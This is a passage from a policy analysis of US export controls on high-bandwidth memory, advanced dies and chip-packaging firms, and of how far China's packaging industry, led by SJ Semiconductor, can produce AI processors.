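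Getting allies to agree is still the weak point. In November 2026 a Dutch minister said the US bill went too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). By July, Beijing had already condemned the plan to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

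The MATCH Act has support from both American parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add the three measures to the defence bill.

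A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The MATCH Act was among the bill's three chip measures, none of which was yet law on 9 December (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed the wording since April, including the treatment of packaging tools.

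The deadline matters particularly for hybrid bonders because a few dozen could be enough for China's expected HBM output, so even a short delay could undo much of the control. If the final law gives allies 240 days, Chinese companies will have that long to order machines before the United States has to act against exports from countries that refuse. The substitute requires officials to address the risk of stockpiling before they grant extra time.

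## Restricting memory, dies and packaging firms instead of tools

A packaging line needs parts as well as machines. For an AI chip, the most important parts are the processor die and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The United States has restricted HBM since December 2024, and since January 2025 it has checked more closely who designs and packages advanced dies made abroad. Because a packaging line stops when it runs out of memory, these rules can hold back Chinese AI chips even if every bonder and dicing saw stays on open sale.

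### How the memory control works

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM, measured in wafers, according to AI Frontiers. Even if the three had equal shares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be about 3,100, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Two of the three are South Korean, but the foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict their memory even if South Korea does not.

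The December 2024 rule defines the controlled memory by its bandwidth density, which is the number of gigabytes a stack can deliver each second divided by its area in square millimetres. The control starts above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A licence exception covers some uses of memory below 3.3. The table applies both limits to approximate figures for three kinds of memory:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Treatment |
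|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory chip (GDDR6) | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Not controlled |
| Second-generation HBM stack, as of 2016 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Controlled, exception possible |
| HBM stack in Nvidia's H200 | 800 | 110 | 7.3 | Controlled, no exception |

HBM has far more bandwidth per square millimetre than other memory, so the limit catches very few ordinary products. It is also hard to design around, whereas a toolmaker can avoid the control on etchers for through-silicon vias by keeping its machine within the speed limit. To bring the H200's memory down to 2 GB/s per square millimetre, a manufacturer would have to spread each stack over 400 square millimetres. Six such stacks would cover 2,400 square millimetres, nearly all of TSMC's largest one-piece silicon interposer, leaving little room for the processor.

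Exporters need a licence to send controlled HBM to China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. BIS normally refuses these applications, but it normally approves shipments into the embargoed places if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent is based in any of them. This exception helps American and allied companies with operations in China.

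Once HBM is part of a larger product, only the rules for that product apply. BIS reasoned that some consumer electronics contain HBM but raise no concern about AI, and that its controls on finished AI chips would cover the rest. AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies exploited this rule in late 2024 and early 2025 by sending Samsung HBM to China in simple chips that appeared to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis judges that the shipments have stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal.

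Chinese companies can also get HBM legally inside finished chips. Every H200 they buy under the January 2026 licensing policy comes with six stacks. Those stacks give Chinese data centres more computing power, but they do not help Huawei build its own processors.

### The exception for trusted packaging sites

A company may want to package HBM in China for a product unrelated to AI, so BIS created a licence exception for memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The exception depends heavily on who does the packaging.

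The exporter must be based in the United States or a close partner country such as South Korea, and have no Chinese parent company. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors cannot take part, and neither can plants in China that also make advanced-node chips.

A packaging site owned by an American or allied company, even one in China, can send the finished chips directly to their designer, but it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and delivered it to the designer. Any other site, such as one owned by a Chinese packaging company, must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks inside before passing them on. In both cases, the finished product generally has to stay below the performance limits for AI chips.

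Suppose a Korean memory maker sends 10,000 stacks to a Chinese packaging plant and gets back chips that contain 9,880 of them. The discrepancy is 1.2%, and anything above 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before it ships the chips or sends more memory. If it cannot explain the discrepancy, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of spotting it.

This is a demanding standard for advanced packaging, where even TSMC's yield on large packages was only 98–99% in 2026. A plant where 2% of packages failed would probably also have to return the failed ones to account for the memory in them. BIS expected only ten discrepancy reports a year, so it evidently expected little trade under the exception.

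An exporter of bonding machines has no such way to check what its customers assemble.

### Stockpiles and domestic memory

Chinese companies had plenty of time to buy HBM before US controls took effect. The US government signalled for nine months that the controls were coming, and Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks in that time, according to AI Frontiers. BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance until 31 December. In that month, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million.

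AI Frontiers estimates that these stockpiles are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, each of which uses eight stacks:

13 million / 8 ≈ 1.6 million

This assumes that every package works. If only 70% do, the stockpile is enough for about 1.1 million working packages. AI Frontiers assumes the same 70% yield when it estimates what China can build with its own memory.

CXMT makes most of China's own HBM. Eight of its second-generation stacks would give a processor about 2,000 GB/s of bandwidth, less than half of what the H200 gets from six newer stacks. AI Frontiers estimated that the third-generation memory CXMT was developing was three to four years behind the market leaders.

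In February 2026, AI Frontiers published a best guess that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, most of them HBM3, enough for about 600,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100. The second figure follows from the first only if "dies" means complete stacks:

7 million / 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000

If the 7 million were individual memory dies, with eight in each stack, they would make only 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 working processors. The estimate also depends on CXMT starting to mass-produce HBM3 soon after the article appeared. AI Frontiers calls its figures highly uncertain but still expects domestic production to fall far short of demand.

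Scarce memory makes packaging skill more valuable, because each failed Ascend package can waste eight stacks of HBM. If Chinese packaging companies raised their yield from 70% to 90%, the same 7 million stacks would be enough for nearly 790,000 working processors instead of about 610,000. Better bonding and inspection tools would therefore partly offset the HBM control, which is an argument for restricting those tools too. The gain would be limited, however, since even a perfect yield would raise output only to 875,000.

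### Who vouches for an advanced die

A package also needs a processor die, and the foundry that makes it often does not know what the finished chip will be. In its January 2025 rule on foundries and packaging companies, BIS dealt with this by assuming the worst. The rule works in three steps:

1. The foundry checks which process it used. Any processor or other logic die of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer falls under the rule.
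2. The foundry and the packaging company must presume that the die is for a restricted AI chip designed for data centres. They then need a licence to export it wherever US rules require one for such chips.
3. They can overcome the presumption if a party that BIS accepts vouches for the chip.

An approved designer is one such party. A US government committee reviews applications and publishes a list of approved companies. Designers can also count as "authorised" for a limited period while they apply, although ArentFox Schiff notes that this brings extra checks and quarterly reporting. After the application deadline at the end of 2026, applicants can keep authorised status for 180 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

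If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the chip itself and confirm that it has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion. An outsourced packaging company (OSAT) can do the same if it is on BIS's approved list.

The transistor count has to cover the whole package because designers can divide a large processor into smaller dies. A foundry might make a die with 20 billion transistors, which is well below the limit. A packaging company that joins four of these dies is the first to see the combined processor, which has 80 billion transistors, as many as an H100.

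There were 24 approved OSATs in November 2026, six of them Korean (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). As of April, no approved OSAT was Chinese (Wilcox, 2026, *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*). A company with a Chinese parent cannot qualify, even for a plant in another country.

A list of approved companies avoids many of the problems of defining packaging tools in technical terms. A company cannot get onto the list by adjusting a machine's rated speed or accuracy. The rule also suits how packaging companies work, since they already handle every die in the chip and have to know how the dies fit together.

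The main weakness of the January 2025 rule is that it does little about dies made in China. If SMIC makes a processor for Huawei and a Chinese company packages it, none of the three is likely to use an approved OSAT. The rule therefore cuts China off from foreign dies more than it hinders Chinese packaging.

### What changed for packaging companies in November 2026

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the Trump administration to stop contract manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026). BIS tightened the rule on 19 November. The change, as 이 describes it, depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based:

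| Who vouches for the chip | Designer based in an affected country | Other designers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Still accepted | Still accepted |
| Foundry that packages the chip itself | No longer accepted | Accepted below the transistor limit |
| Approved OSAT | No longer accepted | Accepted below the transistor limit |

The affected countries include China, Russia and others that already faced licence requirements for AI chips, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a restricted processor into dies that each stay below the limit. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of such designers when they use factories in third countries.

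The change makes evasion harder, but it also affects chips that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a Singaporean start-up designs a car processor with 10 billion transistors. In October, Samsung could have made the die and an approved Korean OSAT could have packaged it, counted the transistors and shipped it without a licence. Since 19 November, the start-up has needed approved or authorised status, or a licence, even though its chip has only a third of the permitted number of transistors. Korean foundries and packaging companies could lose orders as a result.

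The November rule also withdrew a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips that the government had announced in January 2025 but never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise the new provisions. The rule created a control on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, but it doesn't cover HBM sold separately, which remains under the 2024 control.

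### AMD's plants and Tongfu's permanent licence

Packaging know-how is much harder to restrict than memory or dies, because a seller cannot take it back. In April 2016, the American chip designer AMD sold an 85% stake in its only two packaging plants to affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese packaging company, for about $371 million. The plants are in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. According to Wilcox, China's state chip investment fund provided roughly three-quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, which was treated as a routine restructuring.

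The plants also received a private licence to use AMD's packaging technology. Tongfu told China's securities regulator that the licence was free, permanent and irrevocable, and that it would continue even if AMD sold its remaining 15%. The plants can use the technology for other customers as well as AMD, but the licence is not transferable and covers work only at the two sites.

Wilcox is largely right that export controls cannot reach this technology. A control applies when someone sends or transfers an item, and AMD handed over the know-how nine years before the first US rule on approved packaging companies. But a government can still restrict the dies, materials and new machines that the plants need.

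The licence is also less valuable for AI chips than it may seem. Wilcox describes the technology as foundational processes that advanced packaging builds on. It is not enough to reproduce CoWoS, and AMD uses TSMC rather than Tongfu to package its own MI300X accelerator.

The connection to Huawei is only partly documented. Tongfu's 2016 filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, as an important customer, in a passage about the former AMD plants. Huawei did not announce its first Ascend AI processors until 2018, so the filing cannot show that either plant packages them. Wilcox found no public filing that shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone else, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips.

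Wilcox also points out that in May 2025 Malaysia announced a project to install Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. But a plan to use Ascend chips in Malaysia is very weak evidence that a Malaysian plant packages them. It is reasonable to suspect that AMD's technology has helped Huawei, but nobody has publicly shown that it has.

Tongfu was not on the Entity List as of April 2026. The US government could add it, but that would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. Wilcox says no other supplier could take on that much of AMD's main processor business.

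Listing Tongfu alone might not cover the two plants. BIS has again delayed its rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, BIS would probably have to list the plants by name.

### How these inputs compare with packaging tools

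| What a government could restrict | Suppliers outside China | How a rule can define it | What China has |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Three firms make 97% of world supply | Bandwidth per square millimetre | Stockpiles; older generations from CXMT |
| Advanced processor dies | A few foundries, led by TSMC | Process generation and transistor count | SMIC's 7-nanometre dies |
| Packaging services | Many firms, 24 of them on the US approved list | Company name and parent's location | Four of the ten largest OSATs |
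| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Besi alone in volume production | Placement accuracy | Machines in development |
| Most other packaging tools | Several firms, often in several countries | Limits that also catch ordinary tools or miss AI ones | Imported machines and some domestic ones |
| Packaging know-how | TSMC and other leading manufacturers | Very hard to define | AMD's licensed technology and its own experience |

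HBM is a better target than most packaging tools on all three main tests. It has few suppliers, a simple measurement separates it from ordinary memory, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet match the best foreign stacks. Hybrid bonders such as Besi's have even fewer suppliers, but Huawei can build AI processors without them, while every major AI chipmaker uses HBM.

By contrast, denying China foreign packaging services would achieve little by itself, because China has so many packaging companies. Approved OSATs matter because they come between a foreign foundry and its customer, and China has far fewer foundries to choose from than packaging companies.

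HBM also gets used up, because each stack goes into one processor, whereas a few dozen bonders bought before a control could package chips for years. The 13 million stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled equal less than two years of domestic production at the rate AI Frontiers expected for 2026. Stockpiling can therefore delay the effect of a tool control for much longer than that of a memory control.

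The memory control will weaken if CXMT learns to mass-produce modern HBM, which again depends on tools. CXMT relies on lithography machines from ASML and other equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Most of this equipment is for making the memory dies, where foreign suppliers are much harder to replace than in packaging. As of February 2026, CXMT was not on the Entity List, partly because Japan had lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which AI Frontiers says gets 45% of its revenue from China.

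## What China has achieved in packaging

Chinese packaging companies can still buy most foreign packaging machines, while Chinese foundries and memory makers face controls on many of the machines they need. If packaging tools are as easy to get as Whitney and colleagues argue, Chinese companies should be packaging AI chips in volume, and shortages outside packaging should limit how many they make. The evidence up to late 2026 mostly fits this prediction, although one company does most of the advanced packaging and there are no public yield figures.

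### SJ Semiconductor

SMIC, China's leading foundry, and JCET, its largest packaging company, set up SJ Semiconductor in 2014 in the eastern city of Jiangyin. The United States put SJ on the Entity List in December 2020, and SMIC sold its stake in 2021. According to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026), many observers saw the sale as an attempt to protect SJ from US restrictions.

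SJ earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from 2.5D packaging in 2024, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a brokerage digest of the company's prospectus. Customers send SJ their wafers and pay a fee for the work, so its revenue leaves out the value of the processors and most of the value of the finished chips. The table shows how its revenue from packages with several dies has grown. The 2026 figures come from its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (SJ Semiconductor, 2026).

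| Period | Revenue from multi-die packaging (million yuan) | Share of SJ's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 86 | 5% |
| 2023 | 745 | 25% |
| 2024 | 2,079 | 44% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,782 | 56% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,828 | 54% |

SJ was doing trial runs in 2022 and began volume production in 2023. Revenue grew 24-fold between 2022 and 2024 but almost stopped growing in 2026.

TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that five customers provide more than 90% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue, and the largest alone provides more than 70%. The Star attributes the growth in multi-die packaging to Chinese AI chip designers looking for an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS.

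SJ's main process is close to the original form of CoWoS, which uses a silicon interposer. It also stacks dies with microbumps in volume, while its other processes are at earlier stages:

| Process | SJ's status in mid-2026 | In volume at TSMC since |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer, up to about 3 reticles | Mass production | 2012 |
| Polymer interposer with 2 µm wiring | Small trial production | 2023 |
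| Silicon bridges | Verified, not in production | 2024 |
| Stacked dies joined by microbumps | Mass production | – |
| Stacked dies joined by hybrid bonding | Verified, not in production | 2022 |

"Verified" means that SJ has run the whole process and tested the results. Customers are not yet buying the product in volume.

SJ claims that its silicon-interposer process is of the same generation as the world's best. The claim is nearly right on size. SJ's three-reticle interposer measures about 2,570 square millimetres, compared with 2,700 for TSMC's largest one-piece silicon interposer. But TSMC has since moved on to 5.5-reticle packages. In response, SJ had finished developing a process for a 6-reticle package with silicon bridges by June, but it still had to bring in customers' products.

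In October 2024, Whitney and colleagues reported that some analysts expected advanced packaging to be widely adopted in one to three years, or between late 2025 and late 2027. Chinese chip designers adopted it at the early end of that range or sooner. SJ was already in volume production when the report came out, and SJ says several Chinese designers of high-performance processors had released products with multi-die packaging by mid-2026. Packaging companies have been slower to adopt it, as SJ's 85% share in 2024 shows.

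### JCET, Tongfu, Huawei and the newcomers

JCET is much larger than SJ, but most of its work is on ordinary chips. In June 2026 it opened a plant in Jiangyin for AI computing, power modules and data centres (Li, 2026, *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand*). The same month it announced plans for a 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai to handle AI processors, dense memory and car electronics (Li, 2026, *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant*).

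Tongfu's best-documented strength is its work for AMD, under the licence that came with AMD's former plants. The business that runs one of those plants, in Malaysia, announced a new $454 million site in 2022. Wilcox reports that in March 2026 Tongfu told investors it was pursuing packaging for chiplets, small dies designed to be combined, but described this only as an aim and gave no output figures.

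Huawei designs the Ascend processors, China's leading AI chips, and wants control over how they are made. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described a state-backed network of companies through which Huawei aimed to build domestic capacity at every step, including advanced packaging. Public filings still do not make clear which companies package the Ascend chips.

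The best evidence of how easily a packaging company can equip itself comes from a newcomer, Jiangsu Silicon Integrity Semiconductor Technology. According to its Hong Kong listing documents, its predecessor was founded in September 2020, ordered its main machines that year and reached volume production in 2021. The machines were for plating bumps, wafer-level packaging and several conventional packages. A start-up could therefore buy and install an ordinary packaging line in little more than a year, but this example does not show how easily it could get the tools for silicon interposers.

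*20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, September 2026) describes 20 Chinese companies moving into advanced packaging, including specialist firms and chiplet start-ups. The memory company Biwin announced an expansion that month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Biwin Jumps on USD670 Million Plan to Expand Memory Packaging Capacity* (2026).

| Company | Project | Investment (billion yuan) | Status |
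|---|---|---|---|
| JCET | AI processors, memory and car chips, Shanghai | 7.8 | Announced June 2026 |
| SJ | Bumps, wafer-level and multi-die packaging, Jiangyin | 9.8 | Construction began May 2026 |
| SJ | 3D stacking, Shanghai | 10.0 | Construction began June 2026 |
| Biwin | Memory packaging, Guangdong | 4.5 | Announced September 2026 |

These four projects total about 32 billion yuan, or $4.7 billion. Companies probably wouldn't commit that much if they doubted they could equip the buildings. But none of the four projects is much evidence of what China can package now.

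### Where the machines come from

SJ Semiconductor's production line still seems to rely heavily on imported equipment, though the evidence is indirect. The company warns investors that production could suffer if its suppliers cannot keep getting American export licences and Chinese alternatives arrive too slowly. It also settles purchases and sales in yen and euros as well as dollars and yuan, which is consistent with buying Japanese and European machines.

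SJ is testing Chinese equipment and materials to replace foreign ones. Chinese grinding and dicing tools for multi-die packages had reached trial production by June 2026, while Chinese materials for the same steps were at an earlier stage. In a broader project, SJ is identifying technologies that China does not control and looking for ways to replace them. It spent about 16 million yuan, or 4% of its research budget, on all its trials of Chinese equipment and materials in the first half of 2026.

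China's leading 2.5D packager is still testing whether Chinese grinders and saws are good enough. These trials are hard to reconcile with IAPS's claim that Chinese toolmakers have matched foreign capability in simpler applications such as packaging and testing. The claim may be true of many ordinary tools, but it is too strong for advanced packaging as a whole.

However, whether SJ's saws are Chinese or Japanese matters little to Whitney and colleagues' argument, as long as SJ can get them. SJ's output shows that it can get the tools it needs for silicon interposers while the Japanese and European governments leave most of them uncontrolled, but not that it could manage without those tools.

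### Tools, capacity or yield

Analysts disagree about whether packaging is holding back Chinese AI chips, partly because they define the problem differently. IAPS focuses on whether Chinese firms can make packaging tools. But a country could have all the tools it needed and still be short of packaging for a year or two, because it takes time to build plants and get good results from new lines. TSMC ran short of CoWoS capacity during the AI boom even though it had unrestricted access to every machine.

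*The Lithography Loophole*, published in April 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, names three bottlenecks for China: making logic chips, making memory and packaging the two together. It describes logic as the most consequential and the hardest to replicate. That judgement covers whole stages of production, and the paper gives no separate figures for packaging capacity or yield.

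The hardest step to replicate isn't always the first to run short. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, and the American Enterprise Institute thinks China's existing lithography machines can almost certainly print them. About 65 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer. Even if only one in five worked, Huawei would need:

1.6 million / (65 × 0.2) ≈ 123,000 wafers

The think tank estimates that the machines China bought in 2024 alone could expose several million wafers a year for 7-nanometre-class chips, more than ten times as many. Most of those machines are presumably making ordinary chips, and a fab needs much more than lithography. Still, on these figures, a lack of lithography machines would not by itself stop Huawei from reaching its target in 2026. The case for calling logic the worst bottleneck rests more on the difficulty of printing finer features without EUV,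 which Chinese foundries will try to do next.

A Chinese securities report from March 2026, which Wilcox quotes, took the opposite view, that advanced packaging and testing would cap the supply of computing power. That claim was about capacity. *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) also concerns capacity, and describes the bottleneck shifting into packaging and testing and setting off a new round of investment. Securities firms have a reason to promote an industry whose shares they help to sell, but the many new plants suggest that packaging companies expect demand to outgrow their existing production lines.

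A rough calculation shows how large the shortage might be. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two processor dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 packages. Suppose 20 large interposers fit on a wafer and 70% of the packages work, the yield AI Frontiers assumes:

800,000 / (20 × 0.7) ≈ 57,000 wafers a year, or about 4,800 a month

According to Chen and Li, one SJ project alone is meant to add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging capacity, although some of that is for phone processors. If SJ finishes the project as planned, less than a third of the new capacity could meet Huawei's whole target for 2026. It therefore seems that China can fix a shortage of packaging lines with money and a couple of years, as long as it can still buy the machines.

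SJ's results suggest that its packaging lines were not the main limit on its output in early 2026. In the first half of the year it finished installing a large batch of equipment and put it to use, yet its multi-die revenue rose by only 2.6%. It reported that the core materials for multi-die packaging were in tight supply but did not name them. Silicon interposers, substrates and HBM are all plausible candidates. But new machines also need time to reach full output, and revenue growth can understate growth in the number of packages. In 2025, for example, more of SJ's customers supplied their own interposers, and SJ began making cheaper packages for phones and similar products in volume.

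SJ Semiconductor also warns that scarce advanced-process capacity could reduce demand for its services, and that it may not find enough customers for its new plants. These warnings are weak evidence because companies are expected to include them, but they are consistent with an assessment by CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava. Its *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds that the hard bottlenecks are in lithography equipment and memory.

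None of these accounts measures packaging yield, which could greatly affect their conclusions. At a yield of 40%, the same 800,000 working packages would take 100,000 wafers instead of 57,000 and use far more of the scarce memory. If Chinese yields are that low, packaging is a serious constraint even with plenty of machines.

### How many AI chips China makes

The best test of Chinese packaging came in 2025, when Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of them used TSMC dies that had entered China before US sanctions took effect. Chinese companies had also stockpiled foreign HBM. These stockpiles made the usual shortages of advanced dies and memory matter less for a while, but packaging still had to keep up with about 2,200 accelerators a day.

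China apparently packaged 800,000 chips for Huawei, assuming that Huawei had the work done there. The total may include simpler packages with one processor die, so it is not evidence of 800,000 chips like the 910C. But such a large number would be hard to explain if packaging had been the main obstacle to production.

China makes far fewer AI chips when it has to produce the dies itself. IAPS expects domestic output in 2026 to be only 1–2% of what US companies produce, but it doesn't say whether it is counting chips or computing power. If Huawei turned 1.6 million dies into 800,000 processors and these were 1–2% of the American total by number, US companies would have to make 40–80 million. That is implausibly high, so it is more likely that IAPS is measuring computing power or expects Huawei to miss its target by a wide margin.

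In either case, the gap is too large for packaging to explain. AI Frontiers assumes that Chinese packaging lines have a 70% yield. Raising that to 100% would increase output by less than half, so 1–2% would become at most about 3%.

### Two older dies against one newer die

SJ Semiconductor calls multi-die packaging the most practical way for China to develop powerful processors with its own manufacturing processes. The idea is to make up for older transistors by using more of them. A die cannot be larger than one reticle, so a designer who needs more silicon has to join several dies.

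Suppose a newer process fits twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as an older one and uses 30% less energy per calculation, roughly one generation of progress. A newer 800 mm² die then has as many transistors as two older dies of the same size.

Chen and Li cite an AMD estimate that 5-nanometre silicon costs $5.00 per square millimetre, compared with $1.50 at 28 nanometres. The example uses $5.00 for the newer die and assumes $3.00 for the older ones. It also assumes joining two dies adds $300 and that the pair loses 5% of its performance because each die sometimes waits for data from the other.

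| | One newer die | Two older dies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 100 | 95 |
| Power | 700 W | About 1,020 W |
| Silicon area | 800 mm² | 1,600 mm² |
| Silicon cost | $4,000 | $4,800 |
| Extra cost of joining | – | $300 |
| Total cost | $4,000 | $5,100 |

Joining the older dies recovers nearly all the performance, but the pair does about 35% less work per unit of energy and costs 34% more per unit of performance. Nearly all the extra power goes to the older transistors, which packaging cannot change. Sending 4 terabytes a second between the dies, at half a picojoule per bit, takes only 16 watts.

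Using an even older process makes the trade-off worse. A 28-nanometre process fits only about a tenth as many transistors into the same area as a 5-nanometre one, so a designer would need about ten times as much silicon. At 30% of the price per unit area, that silicon would cost about three times as much, and joining the dies would add to the cost.

Chinese designers face a different choice because they cannot freely order AI processors from TSMC. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. At 45% more, the newer die in the example would cost $5,800 before accounting for poor yield, so the pair of older dies would be cheaper. The pair's higher power use may also be tolerable, since Patel and colleagues found in 2024 that China had no trouble supplying electricity or data centres.

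Packaging can also help with poor yields. Suppose that only 20% of large dies work and that defects fall at random. A die half the size would have half as many defects on average, so its chance of having none would be the square root of 0.2, or about 45%. By making half-size dies, testing them and joining the good ones, a manufacturer would get 2.2 times as much working silicon from the same wafers, minus what it lost in joining them. For a foundry like SMIC, this may be worth more than being able to build very large processors.

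But the pair of older dies uses twice as much advanced silicon as the single newer one. If Chinese fabs are the bottleneck, this method of catching up increases the demand on them. A foundry that can supply 100,000 good older dies can supply enough for only 50,000 such processors, however many packaging machines China buys.

China's competitors can use the same method. Nvidia's Blackwell processors join two large dies made on a newer process than any SMIC uses in volume, so packaging narrows the gap only where China does more of it or does it better. CEIAS judges that the best Chinese chips are still closer in their specifications to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to its current products. That fits Zeiss's view, which Kuo reported in July 2026, that packaging cannot fully replace EUV.

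### Why the record cannot settle the argument

No government has tried a broad control on packaging tools, so nobody has observed its effects. The closest thing to a trial is SJ's history. Throughout its rise as a maker of multi-die packages, American suppliers have needed licences to sell it anything covered by US export rules, yet its revenue from those packages grew 24-fold in two years. This supports Whitney and colleagues' view that a control by one government would achieve little.

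SJ's case is weak evidence of how stricter controls would work. Washington may have granted many of the licences for sales to SJ, and the company could buy Japanese and European machines throughout. The result might have been very different if the Dutch and Japanese governments had also blocked sales to SJ.

The controls on dies and memory also make it hard to see what a control on packaging tools would do. Suppose Chinese companies can get enough dies and HBM for 600,000 processors a year and can package a million. A tool control that cut their packaging capacity by 30%, to 700,000, would not reduce output and would look like a failure. If they could later get enough dies and memory for 900,000 processors a year, the same control would reduce output by 200,000. Evidence that packaging is not the bottleneck today is therefore evidence that a tool control would do little today, but it is much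 weaker evidence about the effect in 2028.

The fabrication controls may even have helped to build China's packaging industry. Chinese designers turned to multi-die packaging partly because they could not get better transistors, and their orders paid for SJ's lines. Without the controls, more of that work might have gone to TSMC, and China might have fewer advanced packaging plants. SJ's growth shows what Chinese companies can do when they badly need packaging and can buy most of the machines, but not how much each condition contributed.
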